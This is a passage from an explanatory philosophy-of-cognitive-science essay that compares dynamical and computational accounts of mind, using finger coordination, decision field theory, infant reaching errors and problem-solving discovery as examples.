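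A programmer can partly solve this problem by adding a clock. If the program measures the cycle length T and corrects the error e at a rate of 0.2e/T, each cycle leaves 80% of the error however long the cycles are, provided they are all about equally long. But if someone connects another loom just after a reading, the program can't respond until the next reading, so a cycle of an hour would still be useless. The program also needs a physical clock that keeps real time, which no Turing machine has.

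The computationalist therefore has to concede the premise about algorithms. To explain why the engine runs steadily, we need to know the cycle time and how the engine responds, as well as the order of the steps. By van Gelder's definition, this description is partly dynamical, because how much time passes affects what happens.

But the fact that an algorithm leaves out timing doesn't show that people don't compute. The control program's algorithm is an incomplete description of the digital computer it runs on, just as an algorithm would be of a person, and that computer still computes. A classical theorist who wants to explain how people keep up with their surroundings does need more than an algorithm, though.

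### What should psychology explain?

Weiskopf thinks the dispute about time comes from a disagreement about multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental states. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn held that each act of dividing 256 by 16 in one's head takes a certain time, but that this duration isn't part of what it is to divide 256 by 16. A silicon device could do the same division faster. He thought response times can help psychologists work out which of two algorithms people use when both give the same answers, but that a theory of cognition doesn't have to predict those times.

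Many dynamicists reject this separation. Esther Thelen and Linda Smith wrote that explaining how cognitive structures emerge and change requires attention to both large-scale patterns and small-scale processes. Weiskopf replies that if the exact timing of a mental process is part of its identity, few creatures will share any mental processes. Even adults and children might need separate theories, because nerve fibres in the frontal cortex keep gaining insulation until adolescence, which speeds up some tasks. He adds that equations fitted to one infant's movements would be little better than "mathematical biography". Psychologists also want to predict what many people will do, and may have to give up some detail to do so.

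This objection has some force against studies of single infants, but less against dynamical models that describe many people with one equation, as the standard model of finger coordination does. Relative timing can also be multiply realisable. Two systems can both obey the choice equation, with different units of time, even if one is a thousand times faster than the other. Absolute speed matters when the surroundings don't speed up or slow down with the system. A tennis player slowed to half speed would still return the serve if the ball and everything else slowed down equally.

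How much timing a psychological theory should include therefore depends on the ability it is meant to explain. Pylyshyn's view is reasonable for mental division, since a slow answer can still be correct, but less so for returning a serve, because getting the racket there in time is part of the ability.

The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested a compromise in which rhythmic brain activity serves as symbols, so timing helps determine which symbol is present. Weiskopf thinks classical theorists should take this seriously but doubts that dynamicists would accept it, because time would then matter only to how the brain implements its symbols.

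### Consciousness and continuous time

The argument from time has returned in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could be conscious. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether computation is enough for consciousness. He suggests that some of what brains do may not be Turing computation, such as electromagnetic fields and fine-grained timing relations, and notes in passing that "only order, not dynamics as such, matters for Turing computation". In a fuller version of the argument, quoted in *only what is alive can be conscious*, two steps of the same computation could be a microsecond or a million years apart, whereas living things have to resist decay continuously and conscious experience flows. A program that met all its deadlines wouldn't rebut this argument, because Seth doesn't define consciousness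 by what a system does. For the same reason, the importance of timing in tennis or jazz isn't evidence that experience needs continuous time.

Even if experience needs continuous time, it might not need a living brain. In a commentary on Seth's article, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Continuous change isn't, since analog circuits also change continuously, and Seth himself describes brain-inspired chips that use them. If consciousness required continuous change, a digital program would not be conscious, but another kind of machine might be.

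## Do dynamical models explain behaviour or only describe it?

Some philosophers say that the equations dynamicists have fitted to how people move, choose and reach predict behaviour but don't explain it. On this view, the equations are like a tide table, which gives the time of high water months ahead but can be compiled from records of past tides without mentioning the Moon. Three models have had most of the attention, and each has a classical rival that explains the same behaviour by a stored program, a calculation or a concept.

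### Two wagging fingers

When people wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, most of them slip into a mirror-image pattern past a certain rate, with both fingers pointing inwards and then both pointing outwards. Slowing down again doesn't bring the parallel pattern back. People who start with the mirror-image pattern don't slip into the parallel one.

Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985), in *A Theoretical Model of Phase Transitions in Human Hand Movements*, described this with a single variable, the relative phase φ, which measures how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 in the mirror-image pattern, called in-phase, and π radians, or 180 degrees, in the parallel pattern, called antiphase. It changes according to

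dφ/dt = −a sinφ − 2b sin2φ

Here a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. The rate of change is zero in both patterns, so whether a pattern lasts depends on the slope of the right-hand side, −a cosφ − 4b cos2φ. For the in-phase pattern the slope is −a − 4b, which is always negative, so small deviations die away at any speed. For the antiphase pattern it is a − 4b, which is negative only while b/a is greater than 1/4. Below that ratio, any deviation grows until φ reaches the in-phase value. If the fingers then slow down, the antiphase attractor reappears but φ stays at the in-phase value, the same kind of hysteresis as in the choice equation.

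The equation reproduces the switch because it was designed to. Fuchs and Kelso (2009), in *Movement Coordination*, say that a model has little value if it only reproduces what was built into it, and they rest their case on predictions about what happens before the switch. Let a be 1. When b is 0.5, a small deviation from antiphase shrinks to about 37% of its size in one unit of time. When b is 0.3 this takes 5 units, and when b is 0.26 it takes 25. So the fingers should take longer to recover from a nudge as the movement rate nears the point where they switch. The range of deviations from which they recover at all should also narrow, from 60 degrees either side of antiphase at b = 0.5 to about 34 degrees at b = 0.3. Because muscles and nerves are noisy, these changes should make the relative phase vary more before the switch and cause some people to switch early. Fuchs and Kelso report that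 experiments found all of these effects.

The classical rival is the motor program, a stored set of instructions that the brain retrieves and carries out. Fuchs and Kelso compare the switch, on this account, to an automatic gearbox, which changes gear when the engine passes a set speed. A gearbox doesn't get shakier as it nears the change, so the slow recovery and growing wobble are evidence against a program that simply replaces one pattern with another. They are weaker evidence against a program that monitors the fingers and corrects them. If each correction arrived a fixed time after the error, it would come later in the cycle as the fingers sped up, and would become less effective. Such a program might also produce a wobble before it failed, though its defenders would have to show that the wobble was the right size.

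Another argument against motor programs is that anyone who can write with a hand can at once write legibly with a foot, using quite different muscles. But this is at least as good evidence for a program that specifies the shapes of letters and leaves the choice of muscles until later.

The equation has also predicted behaviour well in cases it wasn't built for. An arm and a leg have different natural rates of swing, which adds a constant to the right-hand side. If that constant is 0.1, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, the in-phase pattern should be off by about 2 degrees and the antiphase pattern by about 6. The limbs should also usually slip out of antiphase in one direction, whereas two index fingers are equally likely to slip either way. Fuchs and Kelso report that experiments agree with predictions of this kind. *Phase Transitions and Critical Fluctuations in the Visual Coordination of Rhythmic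 Movements* (Schmidt, Carello and Turvey, 1990) reports the same switch, with its wobble and hysteresis, when the two limbs belonged to two people who were watching each other. No single motor program controls both people. Someone could still argue that each person predicts the other's movements with an internal model, and *Entrainment and motor emulation approaches to joint action* considers whether that account competes with the dynamical one or complements it.

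Haken, Kelso and Bunz also derived the equation from a lower-level model, which treats the fingers as two oscillators that influence each other. There, b is proportional to the square of how far the fingers swing. Since people make smaller movements when they move faster, this helps explain why b/a falls. But the lower-level model is less secure than the equation derived from it. Fuchs and Kelso admit that several couplings between the oscillators would give the right result and that none is very intuitive. Leise and Cohen (2005), in *Nonlinear Oscillators At Our Fingertips*, point out that the simulated oscillators take many cycles to switch, whereas real hands take two or three. Cass and Hogan (2021), in *Two dimensionless parameters and a mechanical analogue for the HKB model*, show that the oscillators can also behave in many ways that nobody has yet observed in people.

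A recent experiment suggests that the switch is less automatic than the classroom demonstration implies. Dechaux, Sloan and Kelso (2026), in *On Intention and Fluctuations in the Coordination Dynamics of Animate Movement*, asked ten people to wag their fingers to a metronome that sped up from 1 to 3 beats a second, and analysed the data from eight. Five of the eight switched from antiphase to in-phase when told to let any change happen, at rates between 1.5 and 2.25 beats a second, and the other three never switched. When told to hold on to the pattern, three of those five did not switch and the other two switched later. Everyone did the letting-go trials first, because in preliminary tests people who began by holding on could no longer let go cleanly.

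So researchers have to test a particular person to find the rate at which that person will switch, because the critical ratio of 1/4 doesn't determine it. To allow for intention, Dechaux and colleagues used an extended equation from earlier work, in which a term of strength c pulls φ towards the pattern the person means to keep. For someone holding on to antiphase, the slope there becomes a − 4b − c. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the pattern is unstable when c is 0 and stable when c is 0.3. Adding this term wasn't enough to fit the data, because people who held on at high speeds wobbled more than the extra stability would allow. The researchers concluded that the effort to hold on also adds noise. But they tested only five people, who may instead have kept catching and correcting their slips, which would look like noise in a model without corrections.

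Intention doesn't override the dynamics, though. In *Dynamics governs switching among patterns of coordination in biological movement*, Kelso, Scholz and Schöner (1988) found that when people switched patterns on purpose, the time they took depended on how stable the patterns were. It isn't obvious why this would happen if a program selected patterns at will. Weaker evidence comes from *Aging-Related Changes in Bimanual Coordination as a Screening Tool for Healthy Aging*, where young and old adults tapped finger and thumb less often when alternating hands than when moving both together. We would expect this from the equation, but also from any theory on which alternating is harder.

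### Preferences that build up

Decision field theory, which Busemeyer and Townsend (1993), in *Decision Field Theory*, developed for choices with uncertain outcomes, describes how a preference grows while a person deliberates. Busemeyer and Diederich (2002), in *Survey of decision field theory*, use the example of choosing health insurance by cost and quality. At each moment the person attends to one attribute, and the option that is better on it gains ground. With two options, the preference P for the first over the second follows

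P(t + h) = (1 − sh)P(t) + V(t + h)

Here h is a short step of time, s determines how quickly earlier comparisons fade, and V, the valence, is the first option's advantage on whatever the person is attending to. V varies at random because the person's attention shifts at random. The person chooses the first option when P reaches a threshold θ, and the second when P reaches −θ.

The threshold accounts for the trade-off between speed and accuracy, since someone in a hurry can lower it and accept more mistakes. Busemeyer and Townsend (1992) proved in *Fundamental derivations from decision field theory* that raising the threshold increases both the time a choice takes and the chance of choosing the option with the better average valence. In one of Busemeyer and Diederich's calculations, option A scores 5 on one attribute and 1 on the other, option C scores 1 and 5, and the first attribute gets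 60% of the attention. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increases the chance of choosing A from 58% to 69%, but it also increases the average time a choice takes from about 1 unit to about 6.

A third option, B, has scores of 4.9 and 1.1, which makes it nearly the same as A. When B is added, A wins 31% of the time at the lower threshold, B 29% and C 40%, so C overtakes A. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1972 that people make this kind of reversal, which many theories of choice rule out because they give each option a fixed value that doesn't depend on what else is available. In the model it happens because A and B gain support at the same moments and split the choices made then. At the higher threshold A stays ahead of C, by 37% to 29%, so the reversal should depend on how long people deliberate.

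The classical rival is a calculation. The person multiplies each score by the importance of its attribute, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Even if we add random error to the totals, several findings that Busemeyer and Diederich review are hard to fit into this picture:

- When two options differ in popularity, people choose the popular one faster.
- Under time pressure people sometimes prefer one option, and with more time the other. In the model, attention starts on the most important attribute, and a hurried person decides before it moves on.
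- Adding an option that is similar to A but worse can make people choose A more often. In the model similar options inhibit each other, and an option with a negative preference has the reverse effect, so it gives A a boost.

These findings are evidence against theories that leave out deliberation, but not against computation. In *Multialternative Decision Field Theory*, Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) show that the multiply-and-add rule is a special case of their model. Tversky proposed a rule that is much more like a program, in which the person picks an attribute, discards the options that lack it, and repeats until one option is left. This rule explains why people choose A less often when a near-copy of it is added, but it can't explain why they choose A more often when the copy is worse.

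A different program might do better by picking an attribute at random, comparing the options on it, adding the difference to a running total, and repeating this until the total reaches a threshold. This is decision field theory in discrete steps, and Busemeyer and Diederich calculate their predictions in nearly this way. They find that dividing the distance to the threshold into just over ten steps gives almost the same choices and times as a continuous preference. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choices and average times whether the preference is continuous.

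The theory also implies that someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C more than half the time. Researchers have occasionally reported exceptions, and Busemeyer and Diederich accept that the theory can't accommodate them.

### Infants who reach to the wrong place

If an adult hides a toy several times at one place, A, an infant of about 8 to 10 months will find it there. If the adult then hides it at a second place, B, while the infant watches, and the infant has to wait a few seconds, the infant often reaches to A again. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who made this error famous, thought that infants at this age don't yet understand that an object exists independently of their own actions. His explanation is the classical rival to a dynamical explanation, since it treats the infant's concept of an object as knowledge that guides the reach. In *Cognition as a dynamic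 system*, Smith (2005) objects in general to explaining behaviour by concepts that are separate from perceiving and acting.

Thelen, Schöner, Scheier and Smith (2001), in *The dynamics of embodiment*, explained the error without an object concept. Their model is an activation field, which has a level of activation u for every direction x in which the infant could reach. Schöner, in *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition*, gives the usual form of the equation:

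τ du(x,t)/dt = −u(x,t) + h + s(x,t) + ∫ w(x − x′) σ(u(x′,t)) dx′

The constant τ sets the time scale. Without input, activation falls to the resting level h, which is below zero (and unrelated to the h in decision field theory). In the infant model, the input s comes from the two lids in view, the adult's action at one of them, and a memory of earlier reaches. The last term sums the influence of activity across the field. The function σ is close to zero where activation is low and close to one where it is high, so only active directions have much influence. They excite their neighbours and inhibit directions further away. A peak of activation can therefore sustain itself and suppress others, and the infant reaches wherever the peak is.

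A version with only two directions and invented numbers shows how the error arises. Suppose each lid contributes 2 units of input and the memory of reaching to A adds 2 more there. Hiding the toy at B adds 4 units at B, but this halves every second. When the adult pushes the lids within reach, the direction with more input wins:

| Situation | Input at A | Input at B | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 4 | 6 | B |
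| Delay of 3 seconds | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| Delay of 3 seconds, hiding cue five times as strong | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Delay of 3 seconds, no memory of reaching to A | 2 | 2.5 | B |

Experimenters have tried each of these changes. Adele Diamond found in 1985 that the delay needed to produce the error grew by about two seconds for each month of the infant's age. Clearfield, Dineva and colleagues (2009), in *Cue salience and infant perseverative reaching*, varied the delay and the strength of the cue together, and found that infants needed a more noticeable cue to overcome a longer delay. Linda Smith, Thelen and their colleagues reasoned that if the memory is of a particular movement, it should matter less when the infant's body is in a different position. They had infants sit for the A trials and stand for the B trials, and the younger ones then searched as 12-month-olds do. Infants also make fewer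 errors when the two targets look clearly different.

The model explains improvement with age as an increase in how strongly an active direction supports its own activation. If the resting level is −5 and this self-support is 2, the activation at B after three seconds is −5 + 2.5 + 2 = −0.5. This is below zero, so the peak collapses and the infant may reach towards A. If the self-support is 4, the activation is 1.5 and the peak at B survives the delay. A gradual change in one parameter can therefore stop the error without the infant acquiring a new concept.

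The best evidence against Piaget's explanation is that infants make the same error when there is no toy and the adult only waves one of the lids and puts it back. With nothing hidden, the error can't be a mistake about a hidden object. Michel (2001), in *What is embodied*, asks whether these experiments study Piaget's error or a different phenomenon, delayed-response learning. In the older procedure he describes, the infant finds the toy at A only twice before it moves to B. If the two phenomena differ, the model could be true of the laboratory task and leave Piaget's observations unexplained. But a theorist who thinks infants make the error because they lack the object concept would still have to explain why standing up prevents it.

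The experiments show only that the error is poor evidence about whether infants have a concept of objects, so they may still have one. The model also uses representations. Schöner describes peaks of activation as the units of representation in such models, and the memory of earlier reaches represents past events. The data count against one kind of stored knowledge, but a classical program that weighed recent habits against a fading cue might also fit them.

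### What would make a model an explanation?

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued that a model explains a phenomenon only if it meets two conditions. At least some of its variables must correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the mathematical relations between those variables must correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A model can leave out a great deal and still meet both conditions. But accurate prediction isn't enough, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

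Kaplan and Craver's main example of a dynamical model that fails to explain is the finger equation. Its variable, relative phase, describes the finger movement we want explained, and its parameters, a and b, don't stand for any known part of the brain or body. Buchanan, Kelso and colleagues (1997) call loss of stability the "mechanism underlying pattern switching", but by "mechanism" they mean a pattern of change, whereas Kaplan and Craver mean parts that do something.

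The equation doesn't explain why the in-phase pattern is more stable. The difference in stability between the two patterns is 2a, so the equation assumes the result by setting a > 0. Franz Mechsner and colleagues reported in 2001 that when people hold one palm up and the other down, so that mirror-image movements use different muscles, they still drift towards the movements that look symmetrical. This counts against the suggestion that the in-phase pattern is more stable because the nervous system can more easily activate the same muscles on both sides together. That suggestion also wouldn't apply to two people who watch each other, because they share no muscles or nerves. Several mechanisms might lead to the same equation, and we can't tell from the equation which one is at work.

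Chemero and the philosopher Michael Silberstein defend a different standard. They hold that a model explains a phenomenon if it describes the phenomenon accurately and also predicts what would have happened in other circumstances, as a law of nature does. The barometer need not be a counterexample to this standard, because forcing its needle down doesn't cause a storm. In the finger experiments, people's movements do change as the equation predicts when experimenters change the metronome's tempo, nudge a finger, or have people move a leg instead of a finger.

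Schöner (2019), in *The Dynamics of Neural Populations Capture the Laws of the Mind*, distinguishes powerful laws from mere descriptions. Every law has an "if" part and a "then" part, and the broader the "if", the more powerful the law. Newton's law of gravity, for example, has a broad "if" that covers both apples and planets. A botanist who identifies a plant from about seven to nine features can predict the rest, but only because someone has already dissected that kind of plant and recorded its features.

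The finger equation does well on this test because its "if" covers fingers, an arm with a leg, and two people. Decision field theory also has a broad "if", because similar equations fit how people detect faint signals and recognise things they have seen before. The infant model has a narrower "if". It has made successful predictions about new versions of the task, but researchers choose the strengths of its inputs to suit the experiments, which brings it nearer to the botanist's description.

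Schöner also gives a reason why an explanation need not describe a system's parts. In a laser, the light wave that builds up between the mirrors determines when the atoms emit light, and physicists can replace some 10²² variables with one, the strength of the wave. Leaving out the atoms doesn't make the equation for that variable any worse. *Unifying Large- and Small-Scale Theories of Coordination* likewise presents the laws of coordination as derivable from lower levels. But physicists know independently what atoms do, whereas Haken, Kelso and Bunz chose their oscillators because those oscillators gave the right results. The finger equation explains more than a tide table does, because we can use it to work out how to change the behaviour, but it doesn't yet explain as much as the physics of the laser.

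Decision field theory comes closer to Kaplan and Craver's standard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Drift Diffusion Model* describes recordings from neurons that control eye movements, taken while subjects judged which way a field of dots was moving. The neurons' activity rose faster when more of the dots moved together, and it reached the same level just before each decision, as a preference building up to a threshold would. This looks like a match between a variable in the model and a part of the brain. However, when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced the same brain area in monkeys in 2016, the monkeys' decisions hardly changed, so the activity may reflect the build-up without producing it. The recordings also come only from judgements about dots, and nobody has found neurons whose activity matches the valence of a low premium when someone chooses insurance.

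The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in 2011 that some dynamical models do describe mechanisms, and the infant model was one of his main examples. Its inputs correspond to things that experimenters can change one at a time: the lids, the hiding and the history of reaching. Some of these are outside the infant's head, but Zednik accepts that a mechanism can include the body and its surroundings. He thought the finger equation fitted the law-based account instead. The infant model covers the least ground as a law, but it describes a mechanism better than the finger equation does. Its description is still only partial. Neurons tuned to directions of reaching exist in the motor cortex, but researchers inferred the strength of self-support from infants' errors and haven't measured it in their brains.

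Bechtel, who found a representation in Watt's governor, thinks that each kind of explanation is incomplete without the other. His favourite example, from work with the psychologist Adele Abrahamsen, is the daily clock inside living cells. Biologists discovered that a gene produces a protein that shuts the gene down once there is enough of it. We can't tell from that list of parts whether the amount of protein will settle at a steady level or keep rising and falling. In 1995 Albert Goldbeter wrote differential equations for the parts and showed that the parts could sustain a cycle of about 24 hours.

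Something similar may be possible for the fingers. In 2002 Steven Kennerley and colleagues studied patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain, to treat epilepsy. When the patients drew circles continuously with both hands, the hands drifted out of step. If a and b are both zero, the finger equation has no attractors, and any small difference in speed between the hands will make the relative phase drift in the same way. So in most people, a and b seem to describe, at least in part, signals crossing those fibres. The same equation also fits two people watching each other, where the signals have to travel by way of the eyes.

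## Can dynamical accounts cover reasoning and problem solving?

Wagging fingers, choosing an insurance policy and reaching for a toy all involve quantities that rise and fall. It's harder to see which quantities would change when someone multiplies 37 by 24, plans a week of meals or understands an unfamiliar sentence. Classical theorists argue that these abilities depend on symbols that people can combine in new ways, and that dynamics can describe only the brain processes underneath. If they are right, van Gelder's hypothesis is false for the abilities that Newell and Simon's theory was meant to explain.

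### Sentences without separate words

Fodor and Pylyshyn gave the best-known version of this objection in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Classical theorists explain this by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can be combined in either order. A level of preference has no parts to rearrange. Bechtel quotes a passage in which dynamicists reject the picture of the mind as a manipulator of static structures, so they need another explanation of how such thoughts are related.

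Van Gelder agreed that sophisticated thinking needs complex internal structure, but denied that the structure has to consist of symbols. A small invented code shows how this could work. Let the pair of numbers (1, 1) stand for John and (1, −1) for Mary. To code a sentence, double the pair for the person who loves and add the pair for the person they love. "John loves Mary" becomes (3, 1), and "Mary loves John" becomes (3, −1). Neither number in (3, 1) stands for John or Mary, but reversing the sign of the second number turns the code for either sentence into the code for the other, without first extracting the names.

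Researchers have built networks that do this on a larger scale. In 1990 Pollack, whose recogniser counts with a single number, trained a network to compress branching structures, such as the grammar of a sentence, into lists of numbers and unpack them again. Chalmers then trained another network to turn the lists for active sentences into lists for passive ones without unpacking them.

Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied that a theory has to explain why people who can understand either "John loves Mary" or "Mary loves John" can always understand the other. A network that can handle both sentences doesn't explain this, they argued, because someone could train a network to handle only one. This is a gap in the dynamicists' explanation, but the classical explanation has a similar one. A programmer can write a rule that accepts the first sentence and rejects the second, so a theory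 with symbols must also assume that people's rules are general.

### Does comparing things require discrete units?

In 1998 the philosopher Eric Dietrich and the psychologist Arthur Markman argued that any system that compares pieces of information has to divide the information into discrete units. They based their argument on the history of genetics. In Darwin's time biologists thought that parents' characteristics blended in their offspring, like paint. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would soon remove the variation that natural selection depends on. For example, if each child's height were the average of its parents' heights and people paired off at random, the variance in height would halve every generation, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten generations. Mendel's theory avoids this problem because genes are discrete and don't blend.

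Dietrich and Markman argued that all thinking involves matching and comparing, which need discrete units of information. They also argued that a process that works on discrete units is probably a computation, and concluded that thinking is computation. In their view, dynamics describes the brain processes beneath thinking and some of the processes of perception and movement.

Van Gelder's counterexample was a pair of balance scales. With 100 grams on one side and 101 on the other, the scales tip towards the heavier weight. If the weights represent something, the scales have compared two representations that vary continuously. He suspected that genes are discrete because of what genes do, not because of a general fact about information.

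People sometimes compare symbols as if they were comparing physical quantities. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close together, such as 8 and 9, than when they are far apart, such as 2 and 9. A program that looked up the order of the digits in a table should take no longer for 8 and 9. A mechanism that turned the digits into quantities and compared those would take longer, because small differences are harder to detect.

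So comparison doesn't require discrete units, but long chains of reasoning may. An intermediate result in a calculation has to stay accurate through repeated copying. If each of 100 steps adds an independent random error of about 1% to a stored quantity, the total error will typically be about 10%. Attractors prevent this build-up in a computer's memory, and they could do the same in a brain. But if a brain reasoned by moving from one attractor to another according to rules, it might be a digital computer at the level that matters, by van Gelder's own account of the Macintosh.

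Dietrich and Markman later edited a book, *Cognitive Dynamics* (2000), that defends representation and computation against dynamicists and other critics. *Dynamics or Representational Epicycles?*, a review of the book by Schvaneveldt and Van Orden, observes that its contributors meet the criticism by allowing representations themselves to be dynamic. The review's title compares this to astronomers adding circles to the planets' orbits to keep Ptolemy's theory going. The comparison is fair if "representation" can stretch to fit any result, but less fair to a theorist who specifies what a dynamic representation stands for and what would happen if it changed.

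### Could a dynamical system write an article?

The artificial intelligence researcher Bundy (1998), in *Leaky virtual machines and the best of both worlds*, used the writing of van Gelder's article as a test case. Van Gelder had to refine definitions, marshal arguments, collect examples, order the material and choose his words. Bundy asked what the variables would be in a dynamical model of this process, how anyone would measure distances between their values, and which differential equations would govern them. He thought such a model very unlikely, though he didn't say it was impossible, given how much better symbolic programs had done at planning, diagnosis and proving theorems.

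Van Gelder replied that the difficulty of imagining such a model proved little, and that classical theorists couldn't explain how people write articles either. Programmers had tried and failed to make computers do much simpler things.

That reply is out of date, since large language models now write fluent articles, but their success doesn't clearly favour either side. Gregoromichelaki and Mills explain it in dynamical terms. Following the psychologist Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, they treat words as constraints on how people interact, not as a code for things in the world. Established forms of language change slowly, so they can steer a conversation, which changes much faster. Written text preserves many of the resulting patterns, and a language model picks them up by learning how texts continue. This helps explain why text contains so much to learn, but not what kind of system learns it.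 A language model takes in and produces discrete symbols, but calculates with long lists of numbers in between. Like the choice equation stored to eight digits, it seems to be both a digital computer and a quantitative system by van Gelder's definitions.

Bundy proposed combining the two approaches through a virtual machine. Computer scientists think of a computer as a stack of levels, each providing the machinery for the one above. Someone writing a spreadsheet formula, for example, can use the spreadsheet's operations without thinking about circuits. Bundy suggested that the brain's dynamics might similarly provide a symbolic machine on which people reason.

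Engineers try to keep the levels of a machine separate, but in a symbolic machine built on dynamics, properties of the lower level might affect the reasoning above. Bundy pointed to networks that store logical statements and mix up the details when they retrieve them. Suppose a network stores descriptions of three suspects. Smith is tall and dark, without glasses. Jones is tall and fair, with glasses. Brown is short and dark, with glasses. Two of the three are tall, two are dark and two wear glasses, so a network that adds the descriptions together may retrieve a tall, dark suspect with glasses, who matches none of the three. Bundy thought that effects like this could explain both the power of human thinking and its mistakes.

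People seem to form typical cases this way. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots, each a distorted version of a prototype they hadn't seen. People later classified the prototypes about as well as the patterns they had practised on. However, a classical program written to calculate averages would do the same. Mixing that interferes with the task would be better evidence of a leak, as in Noelle's sorting task, where similar examples made it harder to follow a rule.

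### A discovery about gears

Damian Stephen, James Dixon and colleagues looked for dynamics in problem solving itself. They showed people pictures of interlocking gears, told them that the first gear turned clockwise, and asked which way the last one would turn. The slowest method is to trace how the teeth of each gear push the next. A quicker one is to notice that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions and go along the chain saying "clockwise, anticlockwise". The quickest is to use parity, because the last gear turns the same way as the first if the number of gears is odd and the opposite way if it is even.

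In their 2009 study, 33 undergraduates solved 32 of these problems after four practice trials. The participants thought aloud so the researchers could tell which method they used, and a camera recorded their gaze 60 times a second. Nobody told them about parity, and the gears in the pictures didn't move while they worked out an answer. Before discovering parity, participants traced the forces on 65% of trials and used alternation on the other 35%. They got 84% of these answers right, so frequent failure wasn't forcing them to look for a new method. Still, 22 of the 33 discovered parity, half of them by about the twentieth trial.

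The researchers calculated the direction of each small shift in gaze, then looked for stretches of a trial that closely followed the pattern of an earlier stretch. They measured disorder by the entropy of the lengths of these repeated stretches:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of repeated stretches that are i samples long. If all the stretches are the same length, the entropy is zero. If there are three stretches, each a different length, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

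The prediction came from physics, where a system moving from one stable pattern to another behaves in a more disorderly way as the old pattern breaks down and a more orderly way as the new one forms. If discovering parity were a transition of this kind, entropy should rise and then fall shortly before the discovery. It did, and more steeply over the six trials before a discovery than over the six trials before other trials. A second measure, which compares slow and fast fluctuations in gaze, also rose and then fell among the people who discovered parity, but not among those who didn't. Response times, accuracy and the number of times people's eyes paused did not predict discovery.

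In two related experiments, the group tracked people's hands as they traced the gears. Entropy again rose and fell before people discovered alternation. In the second experiment, people discovered it sooner when their surroundings were made more disorderly. Because the experimenters introduced this change rather than only observing it, it is better evidence of a cause.

The evidence from gaze is weaker. If entropy had no connection with discovery, a difference this large in the shape of the curve would still turn up about 3% of the time. Even a real rise and fall could have ordinary explanations. Someone trying out several approaches will probably look around more, then settle down once one approach begins to work. A classical program that moved a camera while testing methods might do the same. Some participants may also have started counting gears silently a few trials before they mentioned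 odd and even numbers, in which case the change in gaze would be an early sign of the new method, not of the process that produced it.

The study also lacks an equation that describes the solver. The researchers used the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's equations for a heated fluid to illustrate how entropy changes during a transition, but didn't claim that people's thoughts obey them. The finger equation predicts both when the old pattern will fail and which pattern will replace it. The rise and fall in entropy helps predict when someone will find a new method, but it would presumably look the same for a method other than parity.

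### How does a search program discover anything?

The General Problem Solver has the opposite limitation, because it searches a problem space that someone has already defined. For the gears, the states could be the directions worked out so far, and the only operator could be "work out the direction of the next gear". This program would solve every problem with a single chain of gears, but no sequence of its moves would lead it to count the gears. Stephen, Dixon and colleagues therefore had good reason to ask where a new way of seeing the problem comes from.

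Classical theorists had tried to answer this. In 1990 Craig Kaplan and Simon studied a puzzle in which people must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. People try arrangement after arrangement, but none can work. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, and the missing corners are the same colour, so there are 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Kaplan and Simon treated finding this explanation as a search among ways of representing the puzzle. One rule of thumb that guides the search is to look for whatever stays the same across failed attempts.

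Another program models a discovery that the gear researchers gave as an example of new structure. Children who add 4 and 2 by counting out both numbers on their fingers later start counting on from the larger number ("four, five, six") without being taught. In Jeff Shrager and Robert Siegler's 1998 program, practice with the old method frees resources for examining its steps, and rules for spotting redundant steps then produce the shorter method.

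These programs specify what the solver discovers, but their designers had to supply the rules for changing methods. Stephen, Dixon and colleagues wanted to avoid such rules because they thought new structure could arise from interactions among a system's parts, as rolling currents form in a heated fluid without anyone designing them. To explain the discovery of parity this way, they would have to show how such interactions produce a rule about odd and even numbers. Until they do, the classical programs explain more about the content of a discovery, while the gear experiments reveal more about its timing.

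### Self-organisation takes time too

In 2012 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued that some tasks have constraints that no procedure, including self-organisation, can reliably satisfy in a realistic amount of time. Self-organisation is the formation of order without a central controller. It might let the brain and body settle into a state that satisfies all the constraints of a task without the exponential searches that classical models face, but van Rooij objected that settling also takes time.

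A small seating problem shows the difficulty. Ann, Bob, Cal and Dan are sitting at two tables. Ann and Bob dislike each other, as do Bob and Cal, Cal and Dan, and Dan and Ann. Guests change tables whenever they would then sit with fewer people they dislike. If Ann and Bob start at one table and Cal and Dan at the other, each guest has one disliked person at their own table and one at the other. Nobody gains by moving, so they all stay where they are, even though seating Ann with Cal and Bob with Dan would separate everyone from the people they dislike.

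With four guests, a few random moves would solve this. With three tables and a long guest list, it becomes the kind of problem van Rooij had in mind. There are 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, ways to seat 40 guests at three tables, and checking a billion a second would take nearly 400 years. Better methods can handle 40 guests easily, but the worst-case time for every known method still grows exponentially with the number of guests. Computer scientists have proved that a method that is fast for every guest list would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem just as hard, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

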